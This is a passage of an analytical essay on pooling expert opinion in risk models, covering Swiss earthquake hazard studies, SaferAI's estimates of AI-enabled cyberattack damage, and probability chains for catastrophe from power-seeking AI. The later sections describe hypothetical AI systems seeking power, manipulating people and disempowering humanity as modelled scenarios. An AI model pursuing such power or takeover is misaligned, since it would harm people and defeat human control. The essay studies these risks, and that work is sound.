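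His last objection was a practical one, that very wide probability curves give a decision maker almost no guidance. He wanted the uncertainty in hazard studies kept within a factor of ten. Results from an earlier risk model of the Gösgen plant show why this mattered to him. Narrowing the uncertainty in the hazard reduced the estimated mean frequency of core damage from about 14 to 5.5 per million years, without any change to the plant. Strengthening 58 masonry walls then reduced it to 1.8. The expense of wide ranges for owners is a reason to fund research, but it doesn't show that the experts knew more than they had said.

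### The refinement project

According to ENSI's *Verfügung* (2016), the decree that set the new hazard levels, the regulator accepted in 2004 that PEGASOS had met the method's requirements. It also found the range of uncertainty quite large and thought further research could reduce it. The plant owners' association, swissnuclear, started the PEGASOS Refinement Project in 2008 and submitted the results in December 2013.

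The project concentrated on ground motion and site response, which had contributed most to the spread. The plants drilled boreholes and tested soil samples, and the project developed ground-motion models specific to Switzerland. It held twelve workshops on ground motion but only two for the source experts after the introductory meeting, because swissnuclear expected a limited update of the source models to make little difference. ENSI had accepted this plan at the start but warned that the project would have to test the assumption. Yet six of the regulator's nine comments on PEGASOS had concerned the source models or their links to the other parts.

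The new mean hazard was generally lower than in PEGASOS, while the medians were similar in some cases. For the Beznau plant, the shaking on rock expected once in 10,000 years fell by 22%, 42%, 12% and 12% under the four source teams' models. ENSI traced much of this change to the source models, the part the project had spent the least effort on, and named three likely causes.

- A new Swiss earthquake catalog lowered the magnitudes of earthquakes above magnitude 4 by 0.1. With a b-value of 1, this alone cuts the estimated number of earthquakes above any given magnitude by about 21%.
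- The experts estimated b partly from small earthquakes, for which the catalog's new magnitude conversion was not linear. This raised b. If b goes from 0.9 to 1.0 and the rate at magnitude 3 stays the same, the estimated rate at magnitude 6.5 falls by 55%.
- Some teams set low limits on how large an earthquake could be. The lowest was magnitude 5.5, while a European project that involved some of the same experts had used nothing below 6.9.

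All four teams had seen the problem with small earthquakes and wanted to leave them out. They still included earthquakes down to magnitude 2.7 or 3.0, because there were too few larger ones to estimate b.

The combined effect is clear from how often each study expected an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 within 50 kilometers of Gösgen.

| | PEGASOS | Refinement project |
|---|---|---|
| Range across the four source teams | Every 2,500 to 7,000 years | Every 4,500 to 25,000 years |
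| Combined mean | Every 3,500 years | Every 9,000 years |

For the Basel area, the refined models gave a combined mean of 15,000 years between large earthquakes. But an earthquake of magnitude 6.6 struck Basel in 1356, and trenches across a nearby fault revealed five earthquakes of about magnitude 6.5 in roughly the last 12,000 years, or one every 3,000 years. ENSI concluded that the refined models badly underestimated the rate of large earthquakes, whereas the PEGASOS figure fitted the data. Klügel had demanded that source models be tested against observation, and the refined models, which gave a lower hazard than PEGASOS, failed that test.

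The experts had little chance to notice, because they had chosen b-values and maximum magnitudes separately and first saw the earthquake rates these choices implied in May 2013, two years after their part of the project had closed. LLNL had made a similar mistake in the 1980s, and PEGASOS had avoided it by showing its experts the implied rates before they finished.

The teams' estimates of the largest possible earthquake also barely overlapped for some areas. For the area around the Leibstadt plant, two teams put more than 90% of their weight below magnitude 6.1, while another team's range started at 6. In an ordinary survey of opinions, this gap would be a finding. But here each team's range was supposed to cover the other teams' views too, so ENSI took the mismatch as a sign that the teams had not discussed their models enough.

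### Whether evidence narrowed the range

The overall range of uncertainty narrowed between the two studies, even though the spread among the source teams' earthquake rates roughly doubled. Part of the narrowing came from the project's new measurements of soil that was less well understood during PEGASOS, and from correcting an error that had counted site differences twice.

Some of it may have come from how the experts worked. The ground-motion experts relied heavily on one new method for adapting foreign models to Swiss rock. ENSI praised the method but doubted that it covered all the approaches that informed specialists would use, or that another qualified panel would have chosen it. Experts who share a method will tend to give similar answers whether or not the method is right. ENSI also observed that the ground-motion experts struggled to stop acting as proponents, and that one person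 replaced two who resigned midway.

The source experts' task this time was to update selected inputs to their PEGASOS models rather than reconsider the models themselves. Their ranges left out uncertainty about the earthquake catalog itself, although the change of catalog was a major reason for the lower hazard.

ENSI concluded that the project had probably reduced the uncertainty, but that nobody could say confidently by how much while the source part was unsound.

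### What the regulator replaced

ENSI had followed the project closely. Its review team of three outside experts and one staff member, all of whom had also reviewed PEGASOS, produced 396 comments. ENSI met the project's leaders in 2014 and questioned the source experts in 2015, but it still had doubts. It accepted the ground-motion and site-response models but rejected the source models. It therefore also rejected the final hazard results, which depended on all three.

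The plant owners disagreed. In its reply, swissnuclear (2015) pointed out that only six of ENSI's 38 final review items called for significant improvements, one on procedure and five on technical matters. But all six concerned the source models, and an error there affects every hazard curve, so the low count doesn't help the owners much. Their better argument was that ENSI had originally approved a limited update. ENSI conceded that the project had not formally violated the plan, but criticized the project for failing to change the plan once the source models turned out to matter.

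In July 2015 ENSI commissioned its own calculation. The calculation kept the accepted parts and replaced the rejected one with a reproduction of the source model that the Swiss Seismological Service, the federal earthquake agency, was about to publish. The resulting hazard was generally higher than in either of the models the parts came from.

This is possible because the parts are multiplied. Suppose one model has 100 relevant earthquakes per million years and a 20% chance that each produces strong shaking, which gives 20 earthquakes with strong shaking. Another has 300 earthquakes and a 5% chance, which gives 15. Combining the second model's number of earthquakes with the first model's chance of strong shaking gives 60, more than either group of modelers estimated.

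The pooled AI example produced the same kind of hybrids, but the Swiss combination is easier to defend because views on earthquake rates and on ground shaking are largely independent, and ENSI had a reason for choosing each part. The combination still carries a technical risk, because a source model from elsewhere may not measure magnitude in the same way as the ground-motion model. ENSI had complained that swissnuclear never showed this consistency between its own source and ground-motion models.

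ENSI gave three reasons for adopting the combined model: its source part reproduced the latest work of the national authority on earthquakes, ENSI had already accepted the other parts, and the higher results erred on the side of safety. The first two are reasons to trust the model, but the third is a reason to prefer it when unsure, and would apply equally to a model whose results were too high. The third reason reflects a regulator's judgment about which error is worse, and no panel of seismologists had the authority to make that judgment.

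The decree of 26 May 2016 made the new levels binding under the name ENSI-2015. In the copy addressed to Gösgen, where Klügel worked, ENSI ordered the plant to redo its safety analyses in stages by September 2020 and gave it 30 days to appeal to the Federal Administrative Court. Sixteen years of elicitation and review had produced weights for the branches inside each model, but none for choosing between the owners' source model and the Seismological Service's, and ENSI used one and gave the other zero weight.

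The regulator could do this without discarding the rest because the project had documented earthquake sources, ground motion and site response separately. With only a combined hazard curve, it would have had to accept or reject the whole study. A regulator given a single pooled probability of an AI catastrophe would face the same choice.

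## Cyber-risk models that sample one expert at a time

ENSI could combine parts of different earthquake models because views on those parts were largely independent, but an AI expert's answers at different steps tend to be related. In December 2025, SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, published a method that keeps each expert's answers together. Each run of its model takes every input from a single expert, chosen at random.

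*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine, in which a criminal group steals a small company's data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. For the other eight, the team used a language model to play several experts.

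### From attackers to annual damage

The model multiplies four factors:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × P(an attempt succeeds) × damage per success

Suppose, for illustration, that 50 criminal groups each attack 20 small companies a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. That makes 50 successful attacks and $10 million of damage a year.

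The model breaks the probability of success into a chain of steps, each conditional on success in the one before, and an attack has to succeed at all of them. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts what hackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another.

The team first used crime data, incident reports and past cases to estimate each input for a world without useful AI. The experts then estimated how AI would change it. No test measures how many criminals an AI system would attract, so the questions used hacking problems from two collections, Cybench and BountyBench, as a stand-in for the system's ability. Typically, an expert estimated how likely a group would be to complete a certain step if it had an AI system that could reliably solve a given problem but nothing harder. Each expert had 50 estimates to make, covering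 ten inputs with five problems each.

For each estimate, experts gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. They answered alone, discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then answered again. They didn't have to agree or change their answers. According to SaferAI's plain-language account, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a single scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

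The analysts then fitted a curve to each expert's range. For probabilities they used the beta distribution, which can take many shapes but always stays between 0 and 1. For quantities they used a relative of it called the PERT distribution. If the curve runs from a to b and its most likely value is m, then:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

A curve that runs from 2 to 60 attempts a year, with 10 as the most likely number, has a mean of 17. As in the Livermore earthquake study, the upper end of an expert's range can matter as much as the best guess.

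With the curves in place, the computer repeats three steps many times:

1. It picks one of the nine experts, each with the same chance.
2. It draws a value for every input from that expert's curves.
3. It combines the values into a figure for annual damage.

The results together form a mixture of nine complete views, in effect a linear pool with a weight of one ninth on each.

Sampling one expert at a time works only if every expert answers every question, which they did not do in the Livermore study, so SaferAI kept the same group throughout. The drawback is that a malware expert also has to estimate how many criminals will join in and how much the victims will lose.

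### Averaging the answers or averaging the results

Murray and colleagues sample one expert at a time because an expert's answers are correlated with each other. They also warn that experts estimating narrow steps may picture different mechanisms, so a combination of their answers may not describe any coherent attack.

Suppose a concerned camp gives each of three steps a probability of 0.6 and a skeptical camp gives each 0.1. Multiplying the steps gives 21.6% for the concerned camp and 0.1% for the skeptical camp, which average to 10.9%. Averaging the camps at each step first gives 0.35 three times, and 0.35³ is only 4.3%. The ratio between the two results grows quickly with the length of the chain, and cyberattack models have long chains.

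| Steps in the chain | Average of the camps' results | Result with each step averaged first | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.5% | 12.3% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 10.9% | 4.3% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 1.4% | 0.06% | 22 |
| 14 | 0.04% | 0.00004% | 950 |

For two steps, the difference is exactly the covariance between the experts' answers:

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

The covariance is positive when the same experts give high probabilities at both steps, and averaging each step separately then understates the average risk. It is negative when experts who give a high probability at one step give a low one at the other, and averaging by step then overstates the average risk. Suppose half the experts give the two steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other half give 0.1 and 0.9. Both groups put the overall risk at 9%, though they disagree about which step is likely to stop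 an attack. Averaging by step gives 0.5 for each step and an overall risk of 25%, which neither group believes.

Quantities can make this much worse because they have no upper limit. Suppose one expert expects AI to produce 1,000 successful attacks a year that cost $10,000 each, while another expects 10 that cost $1 million each. Both expect $10 million of damage. The average number of attacks is 505 and the average cost is $505,000, so multiplying the averages gives about $255 million.

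Averaging the experts' probabilities with the geometric mean gives the same overall risk whether the averaging is done before or after multiplying the steps. In the two-step example, it gives 0.3 at each step and 9% overall, as both camps say. But the geometric means of an event's probability and of its complement generally don't add up to one. For probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, they are 0.24 and 0.60. The logarithmic pool rescales them so that they do, but this makes the order matter again. It turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.5 at each step, so the combined risk is again 25%.

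Sampling one expert at a time preserves correlations that come from differences between experts, but not those within a single expert's uncertainty, because the computer draws each input independently from that expert's curves. Suppose an expert can't decide whether AI will help attackers at all three steps (making each probability 0.6) or hardly help at any (making each 0.1). She reports a range at each step with a mean of 0.35. Multiplying independent draws from those ranges gives an average risk of 4.3%, although her actual view implies 10.9%.

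This conflicts with the 1997 earthquake rules, under which every expert should represent the range of views in the whole field. If each cyber expert did that, each would resemble the undecided expert, and the links between answers would mostly disappear from the model. SaferAI's sampling preserves these links best when experts report their own beliefs.

A reader of *Quantitative AI risk assessment* suggested that experts would give better estimates if SaferAI described the AI system to them and asked directly about annual damage, instead of using a chain of separate estimates. The reader's example was that attacks might multiply once they became very profitable, which a product of separate factors would miss. SaferAI agreed that treating the inputs as independent was a limitation. But it said experts often interpret even narrow questions differently, and it worried that a single broad question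 would lead them to picture quite different scenarios. Modeling the links between inputs would also require experts to estimate more numbers.

SaferAI could ask each expert for both a direct estimate, which includes whatever links the expert has in mind, and the inputs to the chain, which show where two experts disagree. If an expert's direct estimate were far from the product of their inputs, the difference would suggest a missing link, a misread question or an inconsistent view, and SaferAI could use the workshop to find out which.

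### What the nine experts disagreed about

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack than about how likely each step was to succeed. As the hacking problems got harder and the imagined AI system more capable, their estimates of these quantities spread further apart, while the spread of the probabilities stayed about the same.

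Murray and colleagues note that this may partly be due to arithmetic. If a step already succeeds half the time, AI can at most double its probability, but an expert can predict a hundred times as many attackers. Either way, tests of hacking ability would do little to resolve the largest disagreements, because how many people turn to crime and how much their crimes cost victims depend on much more than what an AI system can do.

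The experts also differed in how much they widened their ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average. Wider ranges might be expected there, since the experts know that their colleagues disagree. The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and their distance from the average ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. An expert with an outlying estimate and a narrow range still provides one ninth of the runs.

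The mixture of the nine views is heavily skewed. Its mean lies above the middle half of the results, so at least three quarters of the runs fall below it. One very high outlier could cause this, as in the example with five earthquake experts, but so could several experts giving wide upper ranges.

The main results break down the uncertainty by input, not by expert, so they don't show how much of it comes from disagreement. Each run belongs to one expert, so SaferAI could use its existing runs to separate disagreement from the experts' own uncertainty, as the Swiss earthquake team did. Nine separate totals, one per expert, would be even more informative because readers could see whether the experts form camps.

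Indirect evidence suggests that the quantities matter a great deal. SaferAI also ran the ransomware model with simulated experts. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. In some comparisons, the human experts expected AI to increase damage by more than ten times as much as the simulated experts did. The quantities alone could explain this, since cutting two of the three by 70% divides the total by about 11, and cutting all three divides it by about 37.

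The skew also makes the choice between mean and median important, as in the earthquake studies. The technical paper compares mean damage with and without AI, while the plain-language account plots median damage for the same scenario. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on any of the exact figures yet.

### Simulated experts and the two human panels

SaferAI relied on simulated experts for most of its scenarios because they are much cheaper than human ones. It gave one language model five professional profiles, such as someone who leads simulated attacks to test companies' defenses. To check the approach, the team compared the simulated estimates with those of two groups of human experts. The simulated estimates agreed closely with those of only one group.

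The two groups came from a pilot that Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. Starting from a 25% chance without AI, the experts estimated the chance that attackers would successfully develop malware with help from AI systems at five levels of ability. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, later put the same questions to newer language models. They calculated that the two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, and that Panel B's estimates were consistently lower.

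GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Panel A's by only 5.0 points on average, so they must have differed from Panel B's by at least 11.6. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than either panel and differed from Panel A by 12.8 points. GPT-5.1's agreement with Panel A doesn't show that Panel A is right. GPT-5.1 would have looked like an excellent substitute for human experts if the researchers had recruited only Panel A, but biased toward high risk if they had recruited only Panel B.

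The choice of language model can also determine which human experts the simulated ones resemble. SaferAI describes its simulated experts as consistent with the more conservative human experts, whereas GPT-5.1 came close to the panel with the higher estimates. Lorenz and Fritz compared the effect of the profiles with that of the underlying model in their rerun of the nine-expert ransomware study.

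| Average difference per question, in percentage points | Before sharing arguments | After sharing arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Different profiles, same language model | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Same profile, different language models | 4.8 | 4.4 |

Five profiles of one language model are therefore closer to one expert than to five. A modeler who added them to the nine humans and gave all fourteen the same chance of being sampled would give that language model 36% of the weight. The same problem arises in a logic tree when an analyst weights models by merit and one is a near copy of another.

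SaferAI's methodology takes a plain average of its simulated experts' estimates for each input instead of keeping the profiles separate. Averaging loses little here because the profiles are so similar. It would matter if the profiles represented a concerned and a skeptical camp, because the average would then create the hybrids that sampling one expert at a time avoids.

The rerun also showed that apparent disagreement can come from a misreading. On the question about ransom payments, the simulated experts gave figures below the level without AI. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay, and that those victims pay $550,000. The question was about the size of a payment, but four of the five profiles for each language model started from $165,000, the product of the two numbers. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level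 of AI ability.

Human experts can make the same mistake. One of the nine gave an estimate three times lower than the figure for a world without AI, apparently without taking that figure into account. A mixture gives such an answer full weight, as if it were a genuine view, so the mistake has to be caught in the discussion between the two rounds.

### A camp's weight is its share of the panel

When every expert is equally likely to be sampled, a camp's weight equals its share of the panel. The table shows the effect on the three-step example for a panel of eight, where concerned members assign each step a probability of 0.6 and skeptical members assign 0.1.

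| Concerned members out of eight | Average of whole results | Result with each step averaged first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 4.3% |
| 6 | 16.2% | 10.7% |

The panel with six concerned members gives three times the risk of the panel with two, although skeptics and concerned members hold the same opinions in both. Replacing one skeptic with a concerned member adds 2.7 percentage points to the risk. Averaging by step makes the result even more sensitive to who is recruited, and the risk then differs more than ninefold between the two panels.

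Chance alone could easily produce such panels. If organizers picked eight people at random from a large, evenly split field, the chance of a split at least as uneven as six to two would be 29%. Real recruitment also isn't random. Murray and colleagues call their nine experts a convenience sample, and 34 of the people they invited didn't take part. If concerned experts in an evenly split field were twice as likely to accept an invitation, they would fill two thirds of the seats on average, and the result would be about 14% instead of 11%.

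This is a practical form of Keith's objection to counting heads. The cyber experts may not form camps, in which case weighting each expert equally is a reasonable default. If they do, a modeler can prevent recruitment from determining each camp's weight by having the computer first choose a camp, with a stated probability, and then an expert within it. With equal weights on the camps, a panel of two concerned and six skeptical members gives 10.9%, the same as an evenly split panel. Each concerned member of the panel of eight then has three times the weight of each skeptic. The modeler still has to justify the stated weights, and a record of accurate forecasts would be a better basis for them than either headcount or an even split.

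### One distribution at each point in the network

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also calls for numerical models of AI-enabled cyberattacks, but it starts from evidence rather than from whole expert views. It proposes Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables called nodes. Each node has a probability distribution that depends on the nodes leading into it. In a network for phishing, one node might be the quality of an email and the next whether the recipient clicks.

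A standard network has only one distribution at each node, so a modeler who has several experts' opinions for a node would normally merge them there, which means pooling by step.

This design fits the aims of Jackson and colleagues. They want to combine different kinds of evidence, including benchmarks and deliberate attempts to misuse a system, and to update the model continually with new information. They also want numerical risk thresholds, so that companies and regulators can tell when an AI system is approaching one. With one distribution per node, an analyst can replace the estimate for a single step when a new test appears, without asking every expert to redo the whole chain. Specialists can also answer only the questions they know about.

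Merging the experts' answers distorts the result when each expert's answers are linked to one another. SaferAI's models are Bayesian networks, which don't require merging. A modeler can add a node that represents which expert is right and let every other distribution depend on it. Choosing that node's value at random is the same as picking an expert at random for each run.

The extra node also makes updating more accurate. Suppose the two camps start with equal weight, one giving each step a 0.6 probability of success and the other 0.1. An attack then succeeds at the first of the three steps.

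| | Chance that the other two steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Merged nodes | 12% |
| Separate node for which camp is right | 31% |

In the merged network, success at the first step does not affect the others, so the chance that both remaining steps succeed is 0.35², or 12%. With the extra node, Bayes' rule raises the weight on the concerned camp from 50% to 86%, because that camp gave the first success a higher probability. The chance that both remaining steps succeed is then 0.86 × 0.36 + 0.14 × 0.01, or 31%. One of the main reasons Jackson and colleagues favor Bayesian networks is that they can be updated frequently, and this difference after updating is a reason to keep the camps separate inside the network.

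With or without the extra node, all the experts have to accept the same network. SaferAI's nine experts could disagree about every number in the ransomware model, but they couldn't add another route to the damage. SaferAI plans to apply its method to loss of control over AI systems, where the concerned and skeptical camps may disagree about which steps lead to catastrophe. The computer could still begin each run by picking an expert or a camp, but it would need to load the network as well as the numbers for that choice.

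## Existential-risk models that mix views or keep them apart

Two models that estimate the risk of losing control over AI start from the same chain of steps, taken from philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI. Bates (2022), in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, mixed different people's answers within the chain and estimated a risk of about 1.6%. A later interactive model lets a user run one expert's answers alone, but only through Carlsmith's steps.

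Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that have advanced capabilities, can make plans and understand their strategic situation. A catastrophe by 2070 requires all six of the following:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems, which do what their designers intend, are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
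4. Some of the systems in use seek power in harmful ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity.
6. This amounts to an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplying these probabilities gave about 5%. He later raised his estimate to about 10%, but Bates could find no published account of which steps had changed.

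Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report and give their own numbers. The reviewers' median overall estimate was 9.15%, but individual estimates varied widely. Their probabilities for the first step were spread almost evenly from zero to one, while most considered the last step close to certain. A few gave no overall estimate because they were reluctant to accept the six steps.

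### How Bates reached 1.6%

Bates, a health economist, wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that wanted to test its own views on AI. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across a wide range of tasks. It gave 3% as an example of a figure low enough to change its plans.

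To match the fund's question, he assumed that AGI gets invented and added a step to exclude deliberate misuse. He then surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert.

| Step, given the ones before it | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
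| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI gains the means to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the six averages** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| Average when asked directly for the total | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The averages are geometric means of the odds, as in the logarithmic pool. Bates thought nearly all of the difference between the two columns came from the fifth step, whether people could contain a misbehaving AGI, but on a logarithmic scale that step accounts for about three fifths of the difference.

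Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%, but that ignores how much people disagree about each step. He therefore borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why nobody has found alien civilizations. In each of 5,000 runs, the computer picks a random respondent's answer to each of the six questions, drawing again from all the respondents for every question. It then multiplies the six answers to get that run's risk.

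About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, and around 5% gave a risk of 50% or higher. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. The geometric mean of the odds across all the runs is 1.6%.

Low answers affect a typical run more than high ones do. Four answers of 60% multiply to 13%, and if the fifth is 10%, the total falls to 1.3%. A sixth answer can't raise it, because even 100% would leave it unchanged. The more steps there are, the more likely a run is to include a very low answer.

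### Where the low figure comes from

The computer almost never draws all six answers from the same person. With 42 respondents and six questions, there are about 5.5 billion possible combinations, and at most 42 of them are views that a respondent holds. Several readers objected to this. One suggested a simple test, multiplying each respondent's own six answers and comparing the results, and Bates did the calculation.

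| | Simple average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own six answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers drawn separately for each step | 9.65% | 1.6% |

Drawing each step's answer separately lowers the average risk estimate by almost half, because people who gave high answers at one step tended to give high answers at others, as SaferAI's cyber experts did. Bates had acknowledged in the essay that the method is "incredibly brittle" when answers are correlated. In reply to the test, he estimated that correlation might be lowering his result by about half, which he didn't consider serious when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten or more.

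Most of the gap between 17.3% and 1.6% comes from Bates's choice of average, and a smaller part comes from assuming that the steps are independent. Switching from the simple average to the geometric mean divides the result by 6 when the answers are mixed and by 7.5 when they aren't.

The disagreement is real, because the respondents' own totals could not have a geometric mean of 2.3% unless some were very low. But the geometric mean is sensitive to a few extreme answers, and another reader asked what would happen without them. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers at each step, the result rose from 1.6% to about 7%. He called this an important limitation that he had overlooked.

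The claim that the risk is probably below 3% depends more directly on mixing people's answers. One reader imagined a person who gives 10% at every step and another who gives 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, so half of the views are below 3%. If the computer draws each step separately, 89% of runs include at least two of the 10% answers and therefore fall below 3%, even though neither person has become more optimistic.

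The claim also fails in two of Bates's checks. Only 35% to 40% of the runs were below 3% when he used just the experts' answers, or an adjusted version of the answers from Carlsmith and his reviewers.

The survey also gives reason for caution about the chain. When Bates asked people directly for the total probability, the geometric mean was 23.2%, ten times the 2.3% from multiplying their own answers. He considered the responses consistent, but he compared the direct estimate with 18.7%, the product of the averages. Respondents may have had in mind routes to catastrophe that the six steps leave out. Or, as one reader suggested, they may not have fully assumed at each step that the earlier ones had happened.

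### Is a spread of opinions a spread of worlds?

The method worked for aliens because Sandberg, Drexler and Ord were asking whether any other civilizations exist, and the average number of civilizations is a poor guide to that. If a coin flip decided whether the galaxy had ten billion other civilizations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would still be an even chance that we were alone. For AI, however, the quantity being averaged is already a probability. If a coin flip decided between a 3% and a 33% risk of catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe would be 18%, and someone facing the risk needs to know that average.

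A reader who worked at the Future Fund's parent foundation made the same point with a bet. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with equal probability, so it is 25% overall. A win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of only 9%, and a gambler who relied on it would turn the bet down.

Bates's results also show the problem. If around 5% of possible worlds carry a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone add roughly 2.5 percentage points or more to the overall risk, which is more than 1.6%.

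Bates answered that he cared more about the distribution than about the average. His example was a house that may have faulty wiring. The house has a 50% chance of fire each year if a bad electrician did the work, and about a 1% chance otherwise. An owner who knows only the average will buy expensive insurance, but would do better to find out who did the wiring and then either sell the house or stop worrying. For the same reason, he wanted funders to prepare one strategy for a high-risk world and another for a low-risk one, and to pay for research into which one we live in.

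This is a good argument for keeping different views apart, provided the spread represents something people could discover. The survey can't show whether it does. One respondent might answer 50% because she thinks the outcome is as random as a coin toss, and another because he thinks the problem is either very easy or nearly hopeless and can't tell which. Research could change the second respondent's answer a lot but the first's hardly at all. In the essay, Bates concedes that his headline figure is really an estimate of what one community believes.

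### What the interactive model lets a user change

Bates saw the lack of models with different structures as the largest gap in his own work, and he expected the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) to fill it. The project had begun by mapping the hypotheses behind arguments about AI risk and the connections between them. In 2023 its members turned Carlsmith's chain into a model that anyone could run in a web browser.

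| Setting | What the user can choose |
|---|---|
| Answers for the six steps | The user's own, Carlsmith's, any reviewer's, several of these side by side, or the reviewers' median |
| Uncertainty about each answer | None, the spread among the reviewers, or a range of levels |
| Weights within the chain | How much each person's answers count |
| General arguments from outside the chain | How strongly they support the risk, and how much each kind counts |
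| Weight on the chain | How much it counts relative to the general arguments |

A user can run one reviewer's six answers alone to get that reviewer's risk estimate and the probability of reaching each stage. Every reviewer who answered has a branch, and selecting several produces a separate result for each, which keeps the spread visible and avoids Bates's hybrids.

The option to include the reviewers' spread again creates hybrid experts, who combine one reviewer's doubts about alignment with another's doubts about takeover. With this setting, the model fits a curve to the reviewers' answers at each of the six steps, then draws from each curve independently. In one run that the builders show, the result implies that half of all experts would put the risk below 1% and one in ten would put it above 15%, but the actual reviewers' median was 9.15%. The choice of reviewers for that run may explain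 some of the difference.

The builders also used the model to examine Bates's result. They started from Carlsmith's 5% and gradually widened the uncertainty at every step. The median fell to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly changed. They concluded that the apparent drop in risk was an illusion for anyone who has to make a decision. If the question is instead framed so that survival requires success at several uncertain steps, widening the uncertainty lowers the median chance of survival, and the risk appears to rise.

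### General skepticism as a separate weight

Many skeptics distrust long abstract arguments about the future rather than dispute any particular step, and a slider for a single step can't capture that distrust. The model therefore has separate inputs for what its builders call the outside view, which judges a prediction by how similar predictions have turned out.

Some comparisons in the outside view give reasons to doubt the risk. Past predictions of human extinction have been wrong, forecasters have often exaggerated the effects of new technology, and it would be a striking coincidence if this century turned out to be the most important in history. Other comparisons support concern. Humans displaced many less intelligent species, and economic growth has recently been so fast that it can't continue for more than a few thousand years. The user rates how much risk these comparisons suggest,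 from 0 for no risk to 1 for certain catastrophe, and sets their weight relative to Carlsmith's chain. The model outputs the risk from the chain, the risk from the outside view, and a combined figure.

If the combination is a plain weighted average, it can express only limited skepticism. Fellows of a research program who discussed the model in a workshop recommended equal weights. With the reviewers' median of 9.15% for the chain and zero for the outside view, that would give about 4.6%. To reach 0.12%, the median among the skeptical forecasters of 2023 (who were considering a longer period, up to 2100), the outside view would need about 75 times the weight of the chain. A skeptic can enter those weights, but the model would then contain little besides the skeptic's starting opinion.

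The model also doesn't give a separate result for each camp's version of the outside view. The two camps in the 2023 exchange started from different comparisons, but the model takes a weight for each kind of comparison and merges them. To get separate results, a user has to run the model twice, once with each camp's comparisons and answers.

### When a camp rejects the steps

The model can't produce a result for a reviewer who declined to use Carlsmith's steps, so that reviewer's entry in the table is empty and their view doesn't affect the reviewers' median.

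Suppose that eight of ten reviewers put the risk at 9% and two reject the model's steps. The model's answer is 9%. If the two expect catastrophe by default and would put the risk at 80%, the average of all ten is about 23%. If they are skeptics who would put it at 0.1%, the average is about 7%. Someone who sees only the 9% can't tell which case applies.

People have objected to the steps from both directions. Like some of the concerned forecasters in 2023, AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that it is survival that requires many things to go right. Others worry that a model built his way would leave out the possibility that humanity muddles through without a plan.

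Even people willing to use the chain had trouble with it. The workshop participants discussed an AI system that gains power legally because people keep handing it more responsibility, and another that takes over quietly through manipulation and economic pressure. Neither fits well with a step that requires $1 trillion of damage. They also pointed out that some AI systems could turn out aligned even if alignment is hard, so estimates of the fourth step have to cover worlds where aligned systems help defend people as well as worlds where no such systems exist. Several participants wanted to split the third step into separate questions about whether someone builds a misaligned system and how hard it is to build an aligned one.

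The builders had hoped to treat conflicting models as competing experts, each with its own steps. They sketched a shorter chain covering only when AGI arrives, whether it is aligned, and whether takeover follows if it isn't. They also named a published argument that treats survival as the outcome that depends on several conditions. But the working model includes only Carlsmith's chain and the outside view. It therefore has separate branches for people who disagree about the numbers and one adjustable discount for people who distrust the whole argument, but no branch for people who would draw a different chain.

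### Scoring models without outcomes

In their September 2026 workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues give two reasons for using several models. First, different decisions need different models. A regulator who wants to know whether a risk has crossed a limit needs a model that is clearest near the limit, while someone choosing between safeguards needs one that traces how each safeguard works. Second, nobody knows which structure is right, so it is safer to keep several models and compare their results.

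One use of several models is the weather forecasters' practice of giving more weight to those that predict better, called Bayesian model averaging:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability that the model gave to what happened

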